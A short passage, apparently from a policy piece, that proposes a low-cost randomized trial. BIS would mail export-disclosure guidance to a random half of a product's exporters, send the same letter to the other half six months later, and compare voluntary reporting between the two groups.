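BIS could also run a simple trial by writing to a randomly chosen half of the companies that export a particular product, explaining the disclosure terms and how most disclosures end. It would send the same letter to the other half six months later. Any difference in reporting during those six months would be due to the letter. The trial would cost little more than the postage, and every company would eventually get the guidance.
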